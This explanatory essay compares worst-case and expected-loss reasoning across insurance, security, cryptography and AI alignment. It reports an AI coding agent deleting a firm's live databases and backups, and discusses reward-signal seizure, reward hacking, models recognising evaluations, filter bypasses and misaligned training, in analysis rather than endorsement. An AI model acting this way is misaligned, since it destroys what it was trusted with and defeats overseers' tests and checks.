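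In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that large insurers were asking American state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their coverage. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, they included AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, whose proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion but wanted the option to do so later.

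In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage under products liability coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers file to use these forms but said nobody yet knew how widely they would apply them. The filings show that insurers want the option to refuse AI claims, which is weaker evidence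 than actual refusals would be.

Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Leading ones have added wording confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a company with $5 million of coverage might get only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Insurers also generally write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder causes the loss. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds, using access the company had given it. Nobody had broken in, so a typical cyber policy might not cover the loss. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advises insurers to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, and what stops the system from reaching data it doesn't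 need.

A few insurers now sell policies for such cases. In November 2026, Rosanes reported on one for small and medium-sized American firms in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it goes on sale in January 2027 and is meant to cover losses when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. Cowbell will have to set its first prices largely by judgment, but it should gradually learn from claims how often these failures happen and what they cost.

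Insurers will learn much less from claims about a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events of this kind. A company may therefore be covered for a mistake by its own AI agent, but not if the same mistake hits every other customer of the provider on the same day.

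## What is wrong with planning for the worst case?

Insurers have too little data to estimate how likely many AI losses are. When nobody knows the odds of a disaster, one response is to plan for the worst case imaginable. Schneier argues that this leads to bad decisions, and Herley argues that it leads to rules nobody can prove unnecessary. Absolutists reasonably reply that a long record without failures proves less than it seems to.

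### Acting as if the worst were certain

At a security conference, a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. Schneier's own answer, later that day, was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. His main argument goes roughly like this:

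1. Every choice, including doing nothing, could end terribly.
2. Worst-case thinking treats the terrible outcome of a choice as certain and ignores the choice's benefits.
3. It can therefore rule out any choice, depending on which disaster someone imagines.
4. So people can use it to justify whatever they already believe.

A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant a power shortage might cause society to collapse. In 2010, planes flying near Iceland's volcanic ash might have crashed, but grounding them might have kept organs from reaching transplant patients.

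The third step applies only to people who consider the worst outcomes of just one option. A consistent pessimist could compare the worst outcome of every option and choose the least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. But the worst outcome of driving to work is a fatal crash, and the worst outcome of staying at home is a fatal fire. Unless the rule accounts for how likely each outcome is, it will often end in a tie.

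Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking requires anyone who proposes a change to prove that the worst case is impossible. He thinks they should only have to justify the change over the status quo. That is a much lower standard, but someone who wants to build a nuclear plant would still have to meet it.

Readers of the blog version of Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* raised some good objections. One said nobody knows the probabilities of nearly unique events, and that inventing them is worse than admitting ignorance. Another pointed to the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico, which he thought the industry had dismissed as unthinkable. A third said the worst case for volcanic ash was damage to whole fleets of aircraft, which could disrupt transport for months. Schneier had counted only crashes, so a more thorough look at the worst case would have improved his comparison.

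### Counting the risks a precaution creates

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) examines the American strategy of attacking possible enemies before there is proof of a threat. It compares this strategy to the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. The paper observes that the political right tends to favor precaution against terrorism and oppose it against pollution, while the left does the reverse. Schneier's fourth step would predict this pattern.

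Stern and Wiener want governments to count four things before they act. A precaution is worth taking if

TR + AB > C + CR,

where TR is the reduction in the risk it targets, AB its side benefits, C its costs and CR the new risks it creates. They mean this as a checklist, and don't expect officials to put an exact price on everything.

They don't think officials should ignore a risk just because it is unlikely. In their example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. They would count it as worse than that, because people mind one mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths.

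Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One count put Iraqi civilian deaths from the war at about 24,000 by mid-2005, and an earlier household survey had suggested 100,000 or more. If the invasion had removed all of that 1% risk, it would have saved an expected 5,000 lives a year. At that rate, it would have needed about five years to save as many people as the lower figure, or 20 years for the higher one. Someone who treated the attack as certain would have expected the invasion to save 100,000 people in about ten weeks. Treating a 1% risk as certain multiplies it by 100, the same 1/p factor by which the harm to a phishing victim exceeds the average harm.

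A full count would also include the Iraqis Saddam Hussein would have killed (10,000 to 20,000 a year, according to one forecast) and any terrorists the invasion helped to recruit. Nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, so the invasion may not have reduced the risk it was meant to reduce.

Stern and Wiener think the public debate put too much weight on whether the weapons existed. A real threat isn't enough to justify a war, because the war may do more harm than the threat. Proof isn't strictly necessary either, since a cheap and safe precaution can be worth taking against a threat that is only possible. Enemies may also adapt to a precaution. After governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists used larger bombs.

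Fear of repeating one mistake can also lead to the opposite mistake. Intelligence agencies had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks and had underestimated several countries' weapons programs before they overestimated Iraq's. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whom Stern and Wiener cite, explained such overestimates by saying that people treat an analyst as a hero if his bleak warning comes true and are too relieved to care if it doesn't. Schneier's account of airport officials is similar.

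### Why security rules pile up

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could show it to be false. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this is true of every claim that some measure is necessary for security:

1. To call a system secure is to say that nothing bad will happen to it, with no end date.
2. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but nothing shows that it is secure, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet.
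3. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary, someone would have to find a secure system without it.
4. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim.

Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that a secure password needs eight characters, since somebody might guess his tomorrow. But a single successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is sufficient. New attacks can therefore justify adding security rules, but years without an attack can't prove that an existing rule is unnecessary.

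Weaker claims, such as "changing passwords regularly improves security", have much the same problem. If users who follow the rule do no better than users who don't, its supporters can say that the attack it protects against hasn't come yet, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Many attacks are also too rare for a comparison to show much. If an attack hits one in a million unprotected users each year, a million of them would average one victim a year, and a measure that halved the risk would reduce that to one every two years.

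As rules accumulate, they can become impossible to follow together. A long random password protects against guessing, a different password for each account limits the damage from a leak, and memorizing passwords protects against someone who searches the desk. A person who followed all three rules for 100 accounts, using fairly strong passwords, would have to memorize the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule is sufficient against one attack, but treating them all as necessary demands something almost nobody can do. People can follow the first two rules if they give up the third and store their passwords in a password manager.

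Herley adds that nobody can rank rules without measuring their benefits. In a survey he cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most. The slides for *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016) include an example of one expert changing his mind. In June 2009, Schneier endorsed a proposal to stop hiding passwords on the screen as people type them. A week later, after a furious online argument, he wrote that he had "probably" been wrong.

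Herley exaggerates when he writes that there is "no mechanism whatever" for rejecting a measure. A year later, NIST advised against both composition rules and forced password changes. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested whether a thief with an old password would struggle to guess the next one. The claim that password expiry is necessary depends on this, though their study didn't refute that broader claim. Officials can also drop a rule for convenience, as they did with airport shoe removal. But NIST advised against expiry seven years after Zhang's study and prohibited it fifteen years after, so removing a rule can take a very long time.

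### What would count against a rule?

Herley proposes stating in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For example, someone might claim that among accounts whose passwords have leaked, thieves will take over fewer of those with two-factor authentication during the next year. If a large enough study found no difference, the claim would be wrong. For lifeboats, the right comparison is between ships that sink. The condition has to be specific. Otherwise, a supporter of almost any measure can explain away a failed test by saying the attackers weren't "sufficiently motivated".

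*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) found that security researchers seldom test claims this way. Composition rules are an example. In 1978, Morris and Thompson recommended both putting digits and symbols in passwords and storing passwords as salted hashes. The hashes hid what users had chosen, so nobody could easily check whether the digits and symbols were making passwords more random. For three decades, hardly anyone tried. Later measurements showed that the rule didn't have the expected effect.

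Herley and van Oorschot also criticize studies that count a warning as effective if users obey it, because obedience may not prevent any harm. They want researchers to look for security measures that minimize the sum of the risk and the cost of defending against it. Even the large phishing trials that came later measured clicks on simulated emails, not actual break-ins.

Researchers have resisted even modest changes. The organizers of one workshop tried for three years to get authors to state their hypotheses. They failed almost completely, because enforcing the requirement would have left the workshop without papers.

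Some specialists object that security can't work like other sciences because it has intelligent opponents who adapt. Herley and van Oorschot reply that pathogens also evolve, and biologists still test their claims. Their reply is a good reason to run experiments, but the results may not stay true for long, because a criminal can read about a successful defense and change his method the same week.

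### What a clean record shows

Fifteen years without a break-in can't strictly refute the claim that a password is insecure, but it is some evidence against it. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

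The approximation works well when n is above about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. After a thousand trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. If each of the fifteen years Herley used his password counts as an independent trial, his clean record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 18%.

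This limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the limit to classify unobserved side effects may make them seem more common than they are.

The 0.3% limit also holds only if the tests resemble later use, and they won't if an adaptive adversary studies the defense and changes method in response. Suppose a filter blocks every dangerous request except those containing one odd phrase, which appears in one request in a million. A thousand randomly chosen tests would find no failure 99.9% of the time. The limit would be correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker who discovered the phrase could get past the filter every time by using it.

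Repeated tests can be misleading too. If 1,000 attempts consist of 50 methods tried 20 times each, and each method either always works or never does, there are only 50 independent trials. This raises the limit from 0.3% to about 6%.

Tests of AI models can have both problems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks with 30 attempts at each, so neither number can simply be used as n in the formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough, a test of any affordable size that finds no harm gives no informative evidence of safety. If a model works out that it is being tested and uses the same strategy in every test, there is also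 a limit to how much any number of tests can reveal.

A clean record is weak evidence of security against a capable attacker, because criminals may not have tried very hard yet. Organized crime ignored cash machines for years, for example. This is the absolutist's best point, but it doesn't mean a defender should try to block every possible attack, because she may have just as little evidence that the next measure would help.

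How much the weakness matters depends on the size of the loss. If a system did fail in 0.3% of uses, preventing a $100 loss would be worth at most 30 cents per use, while preventing a $10 million loss would be worth up to $30,000. A thousand trials without a failure might therefore be enough when $100 is at stake but far too few when $10 million is.

### Finding flaws and setting budgets

Critics and absolutists can agree that testers should imagine the worst when looking for flaws. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories did. Someone claims that a system resists attack, others try to break it, and its designers fix the flaws those attempts reveal. Testers should imagine a clever and lucky attacker, because they would miss flaws if they imagined only a typical one.

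Stern and Wiener also think worst-case scenarios are important for good policy, as long as they aren't the only basis for action. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies didn't use red teams, one of their normal ways of challenging assumptions. A red team might have asked what would happen if Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Finding a flaw doesn't settle how much to spend on fixing it. Herley and van Oorschot complain that papers on new attacks often imply that people should defend against them, without asking who needs to or in what circumstances. Say testers find 20 flaws in a company's software, any of which could expose every customer's records, and the company can afford to fix five. The worst case is the same for all 20, so it can't help the company choose. The company needs at least a rough idea of how likely attackers are to use each flaw and what each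 repair would cost.

The company should also check whether one repair would fix several flaws. A reader of *Worst-Case Thinking* made a similar point about lightning. It is too rare to justify much protection by itself, but it can start a fire, and so can many accidents that happen more often. Precautions against fire may be worth paying for once the owner counts all these causes together.

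## Why does cryptography keep near-absolute standards?

Cryptographers judge a primitive (a basic building block such as a cipher, hash function or signature scheme) by the best attack anyone can describe, and mostly don't ask how likely attackers are to use it. They may reject a primitive even if nobody could carry out that attack.

HAWK is a recent example. It was a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. It was post-quantum, meaning it was designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use if they become large enough. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST when an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a faster way to recover its secret keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack cut the work needed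 to break a small version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, while larger versions remain impractical to attack. No product used HAWK. According to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), its designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public in July.

Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could have restored its strength. But Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK's whole purpose was to be more efficient than its rivals, and larger keys would have made that much harder to claim. The decision not to do so was therefore partly economic. It was also easy, because HAWK had no users to move to something else.

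### Safety at almost no cost

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose an attacker has a billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second. Together they try 10²¹ keys a second, and the full search takes 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 10.8 billion years. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 5.4 billion years.

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to search. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Switching to the longer key therefore takes the user roughly 40% more computing but makes the attacker's search 2¹²⁸ times longer.

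Each bit of a key is like one of the independent defenses in Lohn's formula, with a 50% chance of failing against each guess. But 17 more bits add only about two bytes to the key, and no employee has to remember them. The bits work this way only if the key is random and the attacker has no better method than guessing.

Designers allow for better attacks by adding a security margin, the gap between the strongest version of a cipher that anyone knows how to break and the version people use. Claude's second result was an attack on a version of AES-128 with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. The billion machines could do that in about a week if each operation takes as long as trying a key. But the attacker would first have to choose 2¹⁰⁵ inputs and get the key's owner to encrypt them, which would take 1.3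 trillion years at a trillion inputs a second.

The margin matters because attacks sometimes improve suddenly. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁸⁶ steps. Claude found a 13-round attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic is still working out the details. An engineer who had cut LEA to 14 rounds to save power, because nobody could exploit the known attack on 13, would now have almost no margin.

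### A goal exact enough to test

NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024) carries a discussion of what the agency requires of a new signature scheme. The requirement amounts to a game:

1. A referee creates a secret key for signing and gives the attacker the matching public key, which can only check signatures.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the signatures before it.
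3. He wins if he produces a valid signature on a message he didn't ask about.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An attacker wins even if the message they forge is gibberish. This is as strict as the binary model, but the defender doesn't have to work through a list of attacks. A design that really meets the definition resists every way of playing the game, including ways nobody has thought of.

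An exact goal also makes it easy to show that a design has failed. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and Claude's attack broke it in a few hours. Another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement. By comparison, people argued for decades about whether regular password changes improve security. But some cryptographic claims are harder to check. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

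Someone still has to choose the definition. An attacker who turns a valid signature into a second valid signature on the same message doesn't win the game above. John Mattsson, commenting on the announcement in 2025, argued that NIST should prefer schemes that meet a stronger definition.

### What a proof leaves out

Security proofs in cryptography usually show only that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both depend on a version of "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard for a quantum computer. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key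 Management* (2026), the best evidence that it is hard is that decades of attempts have produced no quantum method much better than those for ordinary computers.

That evidence weakened somewhat in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that Claude had found for some of the problems behind both standards. It beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that don't exist. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers also thought the attack fell far short of breaking either standard.

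The panel's longer-term worry was about the safety margin. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. Larger keys would then add less security than expected. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in "structured lattices", the mathematics both standards rely on, and more in unstructured ones.

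In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized the field's reliance on proofs. They argued that the word "proof" can mislead people about the security of real systems, because a proof is only as good as its assumptions. A proof's guarantee can also be too weak. Suppose the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, but the proof allows breaking the scheme to be 2⁶⁰ times easier. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁸ steps, which the billion machines would finish in under a third of a second. A real attacker can also do things the game leaves out, such as measuring how long a computer takes to sign each message.

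People can make the opposite mistake and treat any mathematical advance as a break. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, warns that weakening an assumption doesn't necessarily break a standard. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), for example, solves a problem closely related to learning with errors. But the algorithm needs many more quantum states than anyone knows how to produce from a learning-with-errors problem, so it doesn't threaten the standards.

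### Slow repairs and secret failures

A popular cryptographic primitive protects billions of devices and is slow to replace. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full adoption. Many applications and devices come with their own copy of the cryptographic code, so organizations must update each one separately. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase.

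Finding a flaw before people adopt a scheme is cheap by comparison. The HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000 to develop, which would be a hundredth of a cent per device if spread over a billion devices.

Failures can also go unnoticed, because someone who breaks a cipher can read messages without changing them. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (2026) reports that some industry leaders, including Google, think a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect one in the 2030s.

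Suppose that in 2026 a hospital sends a patient's record that should stay private for 20 years, and a spy saves a copy of the encrypted traffic. If a quantum computer can decrypt it in 2040, the encryption has failed six years too early. Better encryption in 2035 would protect new records but not this one, because the hospital can't re-encrypt the spy's copy the way it could change a stolen password.

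### Where cost comes back in

Even cryptographers stop adding protection at some point. NIST's post-quantum plan doesn't require anyone to replace an approved symmetric cipher (one in which both parties share a key) that offers at least 128 bits of security. A 1,000-bit key would be harder to guess, but almost no one would benefit.

Cost has also affected the deadlines. According to NIST's 2024 draft on the transition, reproduced in part by the North American energy standards body NAESB, NIST had planned to ban public-key methods with only 112 bits of security from January 2031. Because organizations would be moving to post-quantum methods during the same period, NIST proposed letting them use the weaker signatures for longer, at their own risk.

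Post-quantum methods need more data than the ones they replace. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, report that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with one version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve method. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA, an older public-key method, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). A few thousand bytes add little expense, but finding and replacing every copy of the old methods is expensive. SoylentNews' *New design sets a high standard for post-quantum readiness*, a repost of an article from 2025, describes organizations choosing between spending billions on the transition and using their limited budgets against immediate threats such as ransomware. At the time, only 18% of Fortune 500 companies' networks supported post-quantum connections.

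NIST published its final timetable on October 27, 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives these dates:

| Deadline | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2030 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates quantum-vulnerable public-key methods, so their users must assess and accept the risk |
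| December 31, 2031 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the quantum-vulnerable methods |

The earlier deadline for keys makes sense because a spy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, whereas a forger has to wait for the computer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar timetable, under which high-priority systems should move by 2031 and the rest by 2035. NCSC (2026) calls for urgent action on valuable data and critical systems but recommends "a measured approach" for most users, which is close to Courtney's view.

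Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly where a few companies can make the change for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said this encryption protected over 35% of non-automated web traffic on its network in 2025. By December 2026 the figure for human traffic was 73%, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* (2026). Most of those users probably did nothing except update their browsers. Cloudflare (2026) has brought forward its own deadline for a full transition, from 2029 to 2027. These figures are weak evidence about adoption in hospital equipment or factory controls.

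Practical tradeoffs also explain why ML-KEM survived a theoretical attack and HAWK didn't. The panel of cryptographers recommended continuing with the new standards because delay would keep people on older methods that need far fewer quantum resources to break. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel also recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Adding the 64-byte elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM's 2,272 bytes increases the data by less than 3%. The added exchange would help if someone found a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but it wouldn't stop a quantum computer.

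### Why whole systems are different

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, observed that "cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." The thieves Anderson described had bypassed it at cash machines. Even the flaws Claude had found earlier in cryptographic software were programming errors and left the underlying mathematics intact.

Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of getting into a company's systems with a stolen password and a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking its cipher. Adding one bit to the key would halve the chance of breaking the cipher but leave the total risk at about 5%. No measure as easy as that would halve the risk from stolen passwords. Phishing training, for example, helped only slightly at UC San Diego Health.

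A company's security goal is also hard to define. Its employees have to open attachments from strangers, because customers send them, and nobody can write down exactly which ones to refuse. The goal also keeps changing as the company hires people, buys software and connects new suppliers, so a test of its network in 2005 is almost no evidence of how secure the network is now. Failed attempts to break AES in 2005 still count as evidence that it is secure, because its goal has been the same since 2001.

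Near-absolute standards make sense when extra security margin adds little burden, the goal is exact, and failure is hard to detect or undo. When the added burden is small, it is reasonable to guard against even very unlikely attacks. An exact goal lets people check whether the effort is working, and people can't plan to fix failures they can't detect or undo. Card fraud meets none of these conditions. Stricter checks turn away honest customers, no precise rule separates a suspicious purchase from an unusual one, and the bank can usually spot the fraud and refund the money.

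Patient records are a mixed case. A hospital can't make them private again after a leak, but it has no cheap way to make its staff and suppliers a trillion times safer. It should encrypt the records to the cryptographers' standard and use expected loss, including harm to patients, to decide how much to spend on the rest of its security.

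## Should AI alignment borrow its standards from computer security?

Some researchers want AI alignment held to standards at least as strict as cryptography's. But alignment may share only one of the conditions that justify those standards in cryptography, which is that failures are hard to detect or undo.

The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He doubts that anyone will meet such standards. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a 2022 post in which he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". His case for borrowing from security appears in two fictional dialogues from 2017 and on a page of Arbital, a website that explained alignment and mathematics. A specialist with more than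 twenty years in software security supported it in a 2022 post, *Security Mindset*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A capable optimizer (a system that searches for whatever scores best on some measure) will search any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant.
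2. If it finds a gap that scores well, it will use it.
3. Some of the resulting failures would leave nobody able to try again.
4. So designers should remove such gaps in advance, without trying to guess which ones will matter.

### The case in the dialogues

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of its roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Testers trying a billion random inputs a second would wait about 10²²⁹¹ seconds for the first failure, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Someone who understands the program might find a bad input directly. Coral adds that any process that selects strongly for unusual results can reach states that random testing never would, and that this matters more than the attacker's hostility.

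Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one, such as by encrypting the password file and hiding the key somewhere else. The deeper skill is to remove the need to assume that nobody can read the file, such as by storing only hashes of the passwords. Coral, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, ridicules a system with seven hidden keys, because an attacker who has found two has probably learned to read the whole disk. Lohn's formula for layered defenses also fails to account for the chance that one ability defeats several layers at once.

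Yudkowsky's example from AI is a system that might improve itself overnight, while nobody is watching. When someone told him that dangerously fast improvement was unlikely, he replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer checks it. That rule does little harm if improvement is slow and could matter a great deal if it is fast.

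Critics of absolutism would agree with much of this. Coral mocks websites that demand a capital letter and a digit, and wants users to be able to see their passwords as they type. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes how the Germans added a part to their Enigma cipher machine in 1926 that made it more complicated but easier to break, because it prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself. Adams and Sasse had similarly found that password rules could weaken security.

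Arbital's "Omni Test" comes closest to the binary model. An AI fails if it would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. By this standard, its designers have built the wrong AI, however unlikely it is to gain such powers. Arbital compares this to how NASA would treat a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. The engineers would fix the fault without asking how often planets line up.

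But Arbital calls security against every attack by a superintelligence unobtainable. Its first line of defense is an AI that doesn't want to do harm, with physical and software barriers only as a backup. Herley's argument that nobody can block everything therefore doesn't refute Arbital's position, which is even more pessimistic about blocking attacks than his. The harder questions are whether anyone can build an AI with reliably safe motives, and what it would cost to try.

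### Is training an opponent?

maraoz, in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, defines a vulnerability as a mismatch between a programmer's intentions and what the program does. On that definition, an AI can have one without anybody attacking it. Arbital's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. In another of Arbital's examples, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expected that an AI rewarded for compressing what it observes would do science and make art. It could score higher by creating encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key.

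Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, objected in 2023 that real training doesn't work like this, because rewards shape a network's reasoning without necessarily making reward its goal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, which they would recognize from faces and voices. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he says Yudkowsky's reply rests on an unproven theory of what training produces.

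Pope mainly argues that training has no opponent. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that produces an AI with good values in 99% of runs will keep doing so, because the mathematics of training doesn't adapt to defeat it. He also suggests training several systems and having them check each other. If three systems each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least two did would be about 0.03%. But systems trained on similar data by the same method could easily share a flaw.

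A critic replied that training is itself a search for a program that scores well, and that the program may have intentions even though the search has none. Pope granted that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" at its makers, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. So they disagree mostly about how often ordinary training would produce such an AI.

A commenter on the Arbital page had drawn a similar distinction, accepting that asking for X can go wrong when a system delivers X too literally, but finding it much more speculative that training for X would produce a hostile system that wants Y. The reply was that evolution selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who care about other things. Pope rejects that analogy because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, whereas AI models learn about human values from what people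 write.

How much of the security analogy applies depends on how common misaligned systems are and whether developers can recognize them, and neither side has settled these questions. If such systems are very rare and developers can recognize them, misalignment is a quality control problem, but if they are common or good at passing tests, developers face an opponent they built themselves.

### Do small flaws matter?

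The second premise is that a system will use the gaps it finds. Pope points out that users jailbreak ChatGPT, which doesn't try to jailbreak itself. He adds that no human is perfectly robust either. Extreme pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, but people with good values try to avoid being tortured or starved. An AI that avoided situations that might corrupt it could likewise be safe enough without being immune to all of them.

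Other critics note that neural networks tolerate errors that would ruin an ordinary program. Changing one character can stop a program from running, while engineers can often swap or alter parts of a network without much effect. These critics infer that a small mistake in training needn't lead to disaster.

This tolerance lets a network with small errors do its job well, but it can also hide errors in what the system is trying to achieve. The system may work competently toward a slightly wrong goal, and ordinary tests of competence would not reveal the problem, whereas a crash would at least show that something was wrong.

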